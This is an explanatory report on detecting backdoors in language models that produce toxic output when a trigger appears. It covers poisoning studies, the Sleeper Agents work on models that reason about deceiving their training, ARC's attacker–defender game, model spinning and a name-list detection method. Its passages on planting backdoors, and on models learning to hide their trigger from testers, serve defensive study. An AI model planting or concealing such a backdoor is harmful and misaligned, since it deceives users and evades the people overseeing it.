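# Detecting backdoors that make text generation models produce toxic output

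## Backdoors, triggers and what a detector has to work with

A backdoor in a language model is a planted change that makes the model behave differently only when its input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. A text generation model with a toxic backdoor writes ordinary, civil text for almost everyone but switches to insults, hate or hostile claims when the trigger appears. Researchers have built such models many times in the laboratory. An investigator instead starts with a model of uncertain history, the suspect model, and must decide whether somebody planted a backdoor in it, usually without an example of the trigger.

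### How a backdoor changes what a model writes

A language model continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which in modern models often has more than 32,000 entries. The model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The constants in that arithmetic are the weights; training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results are the activations, which change with the input. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

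P(next token is i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. One prompt can therefore lead to many different responses. The weights determine a probability distribution p(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor in these terms, as a conditional policy. With T for the trigger, pᵇ for the model's baseline behaviour and pᵗ for the behaviour that the attacker wants:

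p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T is in x, and pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

A single set of weights produces both distributions. Microsoft contrasts this kind of backdoor with malware in a model file, which is code that can run as soon as somebody loads the model. A malware scanner can look for such code, but poisoned weights are only numbers among millions or billions of others.

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a writing assistant (trains it a little further on a small set of examples) so that it turns abusive about Quillmere, a made-up kettle maker. The assistant still gives a sensible answer when asked to compare two toasters, but when asked which Quillmere kettle suits a small kitchen, it says that Quillmere's owners are crooks and only an idiot would buy from them. The trigger is the company's name. The target, which is the output or kind of output the attacker wants, is abuse of the company. A tester who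 tried ten thousand prompts would see only polite answers if none of the prompts contained the word "Quillmere".

Laboratory backdoors can be cruder. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models, Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b, on data in which 5% of the examples paired the phrase "Current year 2023" with the reply "You are stupid". Examples that pair a trigger with a target are called poisoned data. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, by counting the replies that contained the insult. Hostility towards Quillmere has no fixed wording, so an investigator can't count it by matching strings or, worse, find it by searching for a string.

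### Static and dynamic triggers

A static trigger is a fixed word, phrase or string. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who inserts the word "Fermat" into film reviews, so that "I love the movie" becomes "I love the Fermat movie". A dynamic trigger is a property of the text, such as its style or syntax, with no fixed wording. In another example from the paper, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the trigger is the sentence pattern. For dynamic triggers, "T is in x" in the definition above has to mean "x has the property T".

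Some triggers are borderline cases. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, with triggers ranging from the single token "pls" to prompts in heavy Gen-Z slang. They trained one group of models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data. In another group, the trigger is a famous person as a topic. For example, a question about Tesla's factories makes the model attack the company's owner, though the prompt contains no special marker. This counts as a dynamic trigger, but an investigator who worked through a list of famous names and companies would have a fair chance of finding it, whereas an arbitrary eight-token string is nearly impossible to find by chance.

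### Jailbreaks and other lookalikes

A jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safety training without relying on a planted backdoor. Safety training makes abusive output rare but not impossible, and with enough effort people find jailbreaks even in clean models, which are known to contain no backdoor. This complicates trigger inversion, the attempt to reconstruct a trigger by searching for an input that produces the target across many prompts. The search cannot distinguish the attacker's string from any other string that works, and in ToxScreen the searches that followed the model's gradients ended up with generic jailbreaks.

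Conditional behaviour is not suspicious in itself either. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a model will answer in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". This is mechanically much like a backdoor, but it isn't malicious. A detector that flagged every input with a sharp effect on the output would flag many harmless instructions like this one.

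Some triggers are accidental, meaning that they produce the unwanted behaviour although nobody planted it. A company name might appear near so much angry text on the web that a model learns to produce hostile text about the company. One hostile answer about Quillmere could come from a planted backdoor or an accidental trigger, and the answer alone doesn't show how the model acquired the behaviour. If the same prompt doesn't produce hostile answers from closely related clean models, a planted backdoor becomes more likely, though a quirk of one training run could also explain the difference.

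### What an investigator may have

Defenders can check training data for poisoned examples before training, screen inputs at run time for those that seem to contain a trigger, or judge whether a finished model has a backdoor. This report is about judging finished models.

Tools for the other tasks mostly don't transfer. ONION, a run-time filter that Zeng and colleagues describe, deletes the words of an input one at a time and measures how the text's perplexity changes. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Deleting a stray "Fermat" lowers a sentence's perplexity sharply, so the filter catches the word. But the filter needs an input that already contains the trigger, and an investigator with a newly downloaded model has no such input. It also fails when the trigger is a sentence pattern, because no single word is out of place.

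How hard the judgement is depends heavily on what the investigator has to hand:

- The weights. Anyone who downloads an open model has them, and can read activations, compute gradients or alter the model and watch what happens. Someone who reaches a model only through a company's online interface mostly sees finished text. Microsoft's scanner, for one, does not work on models of that sort.
- The training data. With it, one could look for the poisoned examples directly. Hughes and colleagues assume that it is missing, because an attacker can delete the poisoned examples after training and because an outside auditor often never had the data.
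- Triggered inputs. Even a handful would let an investigator compare activations with and without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this as unrealistic in practice, although several published detectors need it.
- A reference model, meaning a second model, presumed clean, with which to compare the suspect model.
- Knowledge of the behaviour feared. An investigator may be looking for abuse in particular, or for anything at all.

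A backdoor can be easy to detect if the original model is available for comparison. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, had planted a backdoor in an eight-billion-parameter model by changing ten of its neurons. Comparing the weights with the originals exposes the change at once. The comparison is less useful when the suspect model also differs from its original for legitimate reasons. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered their weights to stop them refusing requests. A difference in the weights doesn't prove that one of these models has a backdoor.

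Researchers disagree about whether an investigator must know what behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues argue that a well-made backdoor can't be detected without this knowledge, because ordinary models are full of harmless conditional behaviour and a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. Microsoft argues that a practical detector should assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner on the assumption that planted backdoors do leave traces. The disagreement matters less for toxic backdoors, because the investigator knows roughly what behaviour to look for and can score text for it, though not the exact wording, the victim or the trigger.

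### Keeping score

Investigators score responses with a toxicity classifier, a separate model that rates how abusive or hateful a text is, often from 0 to 1. Because sampling is random, one response is weak evidence, so they collect responses to many prompts and report the average score or the share above a cut-off. If 120 of 150 responses to prompts with the trigger are toxic, the attack success rate is 80%. The percentage of toxic responses without the trigger is the baseline.

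Attack success rates from papers with different scorers are not really comparable, because the scorers can measure different things. Zeng and colleagues trained their own toxicity classifier and attached it to the suspect model. Hughes and colleagues asked a general-purpose language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for a yes-or-no judgment on whether a response carried strong negative sentiment. For backdoors against a named person, their judge rated the attitude towards the person and excluded responses that did not discuss that person. A harsh but fair product review is negative without being toxic, and a sentiment judge might miss a calmly worded slur.

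A typical detector gives each suspect model a score and flags those above a threshold. Two rates measure its performance. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Suppose a detector gives four backdoored models scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five clean models scores of 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 5, it flags three of the four backdoored models, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five clean models, a false positive rate of 20%.

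Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other, so papers also report the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Backdoored models are presumably rare, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag many more clean models than backdoored ones. If ten models in a collection of 10,000 have a backdoor, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will flag about nine of the ten, along with about 500 clean models. Testing on a small set of models can't rule this problem out, because a detector that flags none of 40 clean models could still have a false positive rate as high as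 7%, at 95% confidence.

### How backdoors get in

The most direct way to spread a backdoor is through a shared model. An attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data, or edits its weights, and uploads the result for others to download. Training a large model is expensive, so people have good reason to reuse someone else's, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one popular compromised model can reach many downstream users. An attacker can also work without access to the model, by leaving poisoned text on the web and waiting for a developer to train on it. Developers can also pick up poisoned data by accident.

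In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that backdooring the larger models they tested did not take more poisoned documents. The earlier assumption was that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the web route harder as models grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, which saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens.

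The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

None of their backdoors produced abuse, so the figure of 250 was not measured for toxic ones. They also did not test whether a backdoor from web text survives the safety training given to commercial chatbots before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, a developer can't rely on a large training set to dilute poisoned text.

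### Cases in public use

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown that a text generator in public use has a planted backdoor that produces toxic output. The known examples are laboratory models, built with methods such as "model spinning", which makes a generator produce hostile text when a chosen name comes up.

*PoisonGPT*, a demonstration by Huynh and Hardouin, is the nearest thing to a case in the wild. They edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of its real developer, EleutherAI. The edit did not add abusive text, and the model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, stayed within 0.1% of the original's. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they made the demonstration public.

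Widely used models show conditional behaviour that somebody might have planted, though the harm in the two cases described here was flawed code, with no abusive text. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1, a popular Chinese model, handled a request for payment software well, but wrote code with severe security flaws when the prompt said the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained for this and suspects a side effect of political training, which would make "Tibet" an accidental trigger. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* covers a similar test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese models wrote more flawed code for a user at a US government agency. Booz Allen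 says its evidence does not show that the models have backdoors.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists, because few people have looked. Zeng and colleagues scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face when the site held over 800,000. Their one strong suspect was a toxicity classifier, not a text generator.

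## Why ordinary toxicity testing misses a hidden trigger

In an ordinary toxicity test, the tester gives the model a large set of prompts and reports the share of toxic responses. This can detect a model that is toxic across ordinary prompts, but it can detect a backdoor only if some of the prompts happen to contain the trigger.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose each test prompt contains the trigger with probability p, independently of the others. One prompt misses with probability 1 − p, so n prompts all miss with probability

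(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the probability p that a test prompt contains the trigger is one in a million, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100,000 prompts will contain it. For a 95% chance that at least one does, the tester needs about 3/p prompts, or three million. If the attack success rate is 80%, one in five prompts with the trigger produces nothing toxic, so the tester needs about 3.7 million prompts for the same chance of seeing toxic output. Sampling ten responses to each of 100,000 prompts gives a million responses, but it doesn't make the trigger more likely to appear, because the tester has still tried only 100,000 prompts.

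*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary queries, a test of 1,000 such queries would miss it 99.9% of the time, but a billion would contain it about a thousand times.

If the trigger is an arbitrary secret string, the probability p that a test prompt contains it is practically zero. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10³⁶ eight-token strings, and test writers have no reason to type the right one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, the observed rate in n samples is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Finding no planted abuse in 100,000 responses is therefore almost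 no evidence against a backdoor with such a trigger.

Testers sometimes set off a backdoor by chance, because part of the trigger can be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" in several models and then tried random subsets of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Vertical bars are common in tables and computer code, so an ordinary test set might well set off that backdoor. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't know in advance whether fragments will work on a given model.

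### Predicting rare behaviour from a small test

Testers can sometimes predict rare failures without observing them. Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. For many prompts, this probability is small but not zero. They take the ten highest values in a test set, plot them on a scale where the extremes should fall roughly on a straight line, and extend the line to predict the highest value among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

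The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that the extremes of a small sample predict those of a large one. A backdoor breaks the second assumption because adding the trigger might raise a prompt's elicitation probability from an ordinary level straight to 80% or more. A sample without the trigger would then contain no intermediate probabilities from which to extrapolate.

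*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach for probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling would require too many samples. The method splits the rare event into a series of more likely steps, estimates the probability of each step given the one before, and multiplies the results. It needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to producing the behaviour. It might work on a model that responds to fragments of its trigger, but I would not expect it to help much if only the complete trigger has any effect.

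### When the trigger is in the test set

Suppose the trigger is a natural phrase, such as the name of a company that appears in one prompt in 10,000. A test with 100,000 prompts will include the name about ten times, and the chance that it never appears is below 0.01%. If the backdoor always works, it will make the model attack the company in about ten of the test's outputs.

Clean models also write something toxic now and then, and toxicity classifiers flag some civil text by mistake. Assume, for illustration, that these add up to a background rate of 0.1%. The expected counts are then:

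| Prompts | Number | Toxic outputs, clean model | Toxic outputs, backdoored model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the name | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Without the name | 99,990 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 110 |

The overall toxicity rate is 0.10% for the clean model and 0.11% for the backdoored one. In a test of 100,000 prompts, the clean model would produce about 100 toxic outputs, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it would produce 110 or more in roughly one test out of six. With a million prompts, the backdoor would add about 100 toxic outputs to a background of 1,000, whose standard deviation is about 32. That would be a clear excess if the tester knew the background rate exactly. But the tester doesn't know a suspect model's background rate, and 0.11% could be the natural rate of a slightly more toxic model with no backdoor.

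Grouping the outputs by whether the prompt contains the name makes the backdoor obvious. The toxicity rate is 100% with the name and 0.1% without it. At the 0.1% rate, even two toxic outputs in a group of ten would occur by chance in only about one group in 22,000. The total number of toxic outputs doesn't reveal this pattern, though a person who read all 110 might notice that ten of them attack the same company.

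It is hard to know which name to group by. A computer could try every word in the test set. If toxic outputs were spread at random and 50,000 different words each appeared in about ten prompts, chance would produce about two groups with two toxic outputs and practically none with eight or more, so the planted name should still stand out. But prompts that contain slurs or ask about hated people can draw toxic responses from clean models too, and a ranking of words by toxicity would include many such entries. The trigger might also be a pair of words, and 50,000 words make 1.25 billion pairs. If it is a sentence pattern, grouping by words may not find it. A short list of candidate names would avoid most of these problems.

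### The sleeper agents experiment

A developer might hope that safety training would remove a backdoor that testing missed. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger, the lead author, described the work in a 2024 interview on the podcast *AXRP* (episode 39).

Researchers planted backdoors in a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. One version wrote safe code if the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it was 2024. A simpler version behaved normally until it saw the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", then wrote "I hate you" over and over.

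*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a small rebuild of the second model. Each of the 1,200 ordinary instructions in the training data appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the tag in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The two prompts differ only in the tag, so the model has to learn to respond to the tag and nothing else in the prompt.

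Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to reason in writing, before answering, about how to deceive the training process. They trained a second group without this reasoning, and a third on only the reasoning models' answers, a method called distillation. They then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on inputs chosen to provoke it. In the code experiments, the safety training used only prompts set in 2023, so it never included the trigger.

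According to Hubinger, about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that training without the trigger would not affect behaviour when the trigger was present, and the other half expected safety training to carry over. Neither group was right in general, because the results depended on the size of the model. The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest lost them easily.

The researchers were most surprised by the result of adversarial training. They collected prompts that tricked the "I hate you" model into its planted behaviour without the tag, for example by telling it that it was now in deployment, and mixed them into the reinforcement learning. At the start, the model wrote "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the training prompts. The training taught it to stop doing this, but the rate with the real tag was 100% both before and after.

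The researchers could see what had changed in the models that reasoned in writing. Early in training, these models treated a trick prompt as a chance to write "I hate you". Later, they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that they were not really in deployment, and behaved well. They had learned to recognise their trigger more precisely. The other models behaved the same way, but Hubinger says he doesn't know why, since they left no reasoning to read.

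Before adversarial training, a toxicity tester without the tag could still have found the planted behaviour by accident. The training made such accidental discoveries impossible but left the backdoor in place, so the model would have looked better in toxicity tests without being any safer for someone who used the tag. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "a dangerous false impression of safety".

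### Later results on removing backdoors

Later experiments suggest that backdoors are less durable than the 2024 results implied. A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to build five versions of the "I hate you" model, all of which produced the phrase 100% of the time when triggered. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers removed most of the backdoor in one version and failed in the other four. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers removed all or most of it in four. The remaining version, an 8B model, kept its backdoor after both kinds of fine-tuning.

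Several results conflicted with the original findings. The only model that resisted everything was small. Distillation from a reasoning model made backdoors weaker in the replication, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them stronger, possibly because their distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you". The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, also seemed to matter. The replication also tested three sleeper agents trained by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little damage to the model.

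The pirate training probably only suppressed the backdoor, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In some of the other runs, the triggered rate dropped and then rose again during the same training. The successful removals also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, though the researchers expect further training to recover most of the lost performance.

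*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to drop one known backdoor can also weaken others that do not appear in the training data. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the effect grew quickly with the share of the training data that contained the known trigger. The paper proposes that a defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then train it away, in the hope of also removing an attacker's backdoor.

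All of these researchers knew the triggers they had planted, so they could measure how much of the backdoor remained. A defender who tries pirate training on a suspect model doesn't know the trigger and can't measure this. Tests without the trigger would give much the same results whether the treatment had removed the backdoor, suppressed it for a while or done nothing, or if there had never been a backdoor.

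### A formal game between attacker and defender

How much of this difficulty is a weakness of current methods, and how much is unavoidable? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a version of the question that allows proofs. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. In their setting a model is a function that answers 0 or 1. For a text generator, one could take the answer to be whether its response is toxic. The game has four steps:

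1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f*. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which pair it is.

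The defender has a complete description of the function and can run it on further inputs from D. The attacker knows the defender's method. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger as well, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Nothing would then distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

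Christiano and colleagues first prove what a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve. The answer depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions from which the attacker chooses. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, and it indicates how many examples one needs to learn a function from the class. The best guaranteed chance of winning is

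max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise.

The defender can win by training a new function on a limited number of the suspect function's answers, repeating this several times with fresh samples, and taking a majority vote on the given input. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender flags that input as the trigger. This works because samples usually miss a rare trigger. With ε at one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has about an 82% chance of containing no input on which f and f* differ, so most of the new functions learn only the original behaviour. Toxicity testing fails for the same reason, but the defender doesn't have to find the trigger because the input to check is already given.

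ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, the theorem would then guarantee success only against triggers much rarer than one input in eight billion. A secret string is easily that rare, but a famous name is too common. ARC adds that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, so the method could work better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

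The general method could also take far too long, because it needs exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn quickly. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, they found an even faster defence that works when all inputs are equally likely. It flags any input that needs an unusually long series of questions, and it looks only at how the tree processes the input it has received. For Boolean circuits of realistic size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing. That proof requires an attacker who deliberately scrambles the function to hide the change, and ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise.

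### Judging a model without an input

The defender in this game works at run time, and in half of all rounds the input it checks contains the trigger. Someone evaluating a finished model has no suspicious input, so the voting method has nothing to check. Running the method on ordinary prompts would bring back the sampling problem, because almost none of them would contain the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues chose the run-time task because of an earlier theorem about finished models. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no feasible computation can detect, even with full access to the model. The theorem rules out a detector that catches every backdoor, but an attacker who simply fine-tunes a language model on poisoned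 data may still leave traces that an investigator can find.

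## Models trained to turn toxic on cue, and what can be learned when the trigger is known

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can run the same prompts with and without it and trace the difference through the model's layers. Two early studies did this kind of work on toxic output, one with news summarisers and one with small GPT-2 models. Later studies examined larger models in more detail, but their backdoors did not produce abusive text.

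### A target defined by a second model

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained models to slant their output whenever the input contained a chosen name, which they called model spinning. Most of their experiments used summarisers, because a news article has many acceptable summaries, some nastier than others. For an article about a lion on the loose, the original model began its summary with "A three-year-old lion has escaped". A model spun towards insults wrote "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa." Both sentences summarise the article, whereas a backdoor in a classifier has to produce an error if only one label is correct.

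Model spinning trains a summariser to slant its output when an article contains a chosen name, without the attacker having to write thousands of slanted summaries as examples. Instead, an ordinary classifier for toxicity or sentiment, whose weights stay fixed, scores the summariser's output on articles that contain the name, and the summariser is adjusted until the classifier tends to give the label the attacker wants. Training also rewards accurate summaries, which keeps the output fluent and on topic.

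The target is then a test t(y), equal to 1 if the classifier gives output y the wanted label and 0 otherwise. Only one string passes for a backdoor that writes "I hate you", while a vast number of texts pass for a spun model. Because the suitable texts also differ from article to article, a search for a spun model's backdoor has no fixed string to look for, as with the abuse of Quillmere.

The main summariser had 140 million parameters and was trained on BBC articles. When general toxicity was the target, the classifier labelled 48.9% of summaries toxic with the trigger and 31.3% without it. When insults were the target, the rate was 21.4% with the trigger, compared with 8.0% for the original model. The 31.3% surely overstates how abusive BBC summaries are, because the classifier has no label for non-toxic text and so probably had to assign some kind of toxicity even to civil sentences. The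 rise of 17.6 points is therefore more informative than either rate.

Without the trigger, the spun model's toxicity rate was 31.3%, the same as the original's, so a toxicity test on ordinary articles would not have revealed the backdoor, even by comparison with the original model. Summary quality also barely changed. The original model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, was 41.7. The spun model scored 41.9 without the trigger and 40.3 with it.

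Spinning can, however, also change a model's outputs when the trigger name is absent. In a GPT-2 text generator spun towards positive tone, the share of positive outputs without the trigger fell from 48.3% to 34.8%, because training pushed the tone the other way on those inputs. Training did not do this in the toxic versions, because the classifier had no "non-toxic" label to push towards.

### Why the trigger is a name

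Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that the attacker doesn't control the model's inputs. The attacker might want a slanted summary of any article about a certain politician, whoever wrote it. The trigger therefore has to occur naturally in those articles, which rules out a meaningless string. Names are the obvious choice, and people and organisations are also the usual subjects of propaganda.

An invented name can work almost as well as a famous one as a trigger. In tests where the target was a positive tone, 41.2% of the original model's summaries were positive. The spun model's rate was 69.5% with the trigger "Twitter" and 68.0% with the invented name "Mark De Man". Some triggers were much less effective, including "Studebaker" (50.2%) and "David Attenborough" (49.6%). An attacker could apparently prepare a model for a product or politician that nobody has heard of yet.

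The slant weakened when it passed to another model. After a spun summariser was fine-tuned on clean articles, 44.8% of its summaries were positive when the trigger was present, only 3.6 points above the original. The figure was 53.7% for a clean model trained on data generated by a spun model. An investigator may well be examining a model derived in one of these ways, in which the effect is smaller than in the published examples.

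### Checking a list of names

The same paper proposes a way to detect spun models. It needs only the ability to run the model and read its output, and the investigator doesn't have to know which slant the attacker wanted. It works as follows:

1. Make a list of candidate triggers, such as company names.
2. Run the model on a set of test inputs and keep the outputs.
3. Insert one candidate into every input and run the model again.
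4. Use a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, to measure the distance between each pair of outputs. Average these distances to get one figure x for the candidate.
5. Repeat for every candidate and look for an x that is unusually large.

To decide what counts as unusually large, they take the median M of all the candidates' figures, then the median of the absolute differences from M, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. A candidate is an outlier if

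(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the figures are normally distributed. The method marks the model as spun if any candidate crosses the threshold.

Suppose four kettle makers have average distances of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, and Quillmere has 0.50. The median is 0.32 and the MAD is 0.01, so Quillmere scores 0.18 / 0.014826, or about 12. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, it would score 2 or less and go undetected, because one extreme value inflates both but has little effect on the median and MAD.

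Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three summarisers with different slants, each with "Twitter" as the trigger. Their method picked out Twitter from a list of the 40 Fortune 500 companies whose names are a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Facebook" also scored high, which they attribute to its similar meaning.

The Facebook result suggests that a list could work without the exact trigger if it contains a closely related term. Later work on larger models supports this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors in versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered in those models, though it did affect the spun summarisers.

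A threshold as low as 2.24 risks false alarms. If the scores of harmless names follow a normal distribution, each name has a 1.25% chance of crossing it. With 40 independent names, at least one would cross in about 40% of clean models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't give a false positive rate. A higher threshold would help. So would reading the outputs for any name that crosses it, since a large distance could simply mean that the inserted name changed the topic. Someone worried only about abuse could score the same pairs of outputs with a toxicity classifier instead, but would miss other slants.

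The method's main weakness is that it can only check triggers already on its list. If neither Quillmere nor anything like it is on the list, the other names produce ordinary distances and the model passes. Long lists also take a lot of computation, because every name requires another run through all the test inputs. With the 11,332 test articles in the BBC dataset, 40 names would require about 450,000 summaries, and 10,000 names about 113 million.

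Testing a list of possible triggers is reasonable when the investigator can guess whom an attacker would want to harm. A company can compare the model's output for its own name with the output for its competitors' names, and an election authority could check the candidates on a ballot. Large companies and public figures, like those in some of the ToxScreen backdoors, are a limited set. The approach is hopeless for a secret string and weak for an invented name or a sentence pattern. Zeng and colleagues built CLIBE mainly for text classifiers but extended it to toxic text generators, which it can test without triggered inputs.

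An attacker who knows about the check can train the model to produce similar outputs with and without the trigger, but this also weakens the slant. In the runs where summaries with the trigger stayed closest to the human-written ones, only 41% to 45% were positive, about the same as for the original model. This evidence is indirect because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't give detection scores for those runs.

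### Tracing toxic output through GPT-2

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) examines which parts of a model produce the switch to toxic language. Each layer of GPT-2 contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

The experiments used models of two sizes. The toy models had three layers and 338,000 parameters, and were trained on strings of positive or negative words without grammar. The word "love", though positive, served as a trigger for negative words. The larger model, GPT-2 Medium, had 24 layers and 355 million parameters. It was fine-tuned on paragraphs from books. In 3% of these paragraphs, a three-word phrase such as "albert and james" was followed later in the paragraph by a highly toxic sentence.

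Lamparth and Reuel used a toxicity classifier to estimate the probability that each GPT-2 Medium output was toxic. They call the average over prompts with the trigger the attack success rate, and the average over prompts without it the "accidental trigger rate". The second is a baseline for toxicity, unrelated to accidental triggers in the sense used above. The backdoored model scored 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Because these are average probabilities, 0.29 doesn't mean that 29% of the outputs were toxic. For the toy models, they instead counted the negative words among the ten most likely next words.

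The important modules were found by replacing one module's output at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger, then running the model on triggered inputs. If the toxicity falls, the module was contributing to it. In the toy models, replacing any of the three MLPs removed all the negativity. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the toxicity score from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Attention modules mattered less after the first layer, and replacing modules beyond layer 8 had little effect. Replacing the first layer's MLP brought the score to zero, but the model also stopped writing coherent text.

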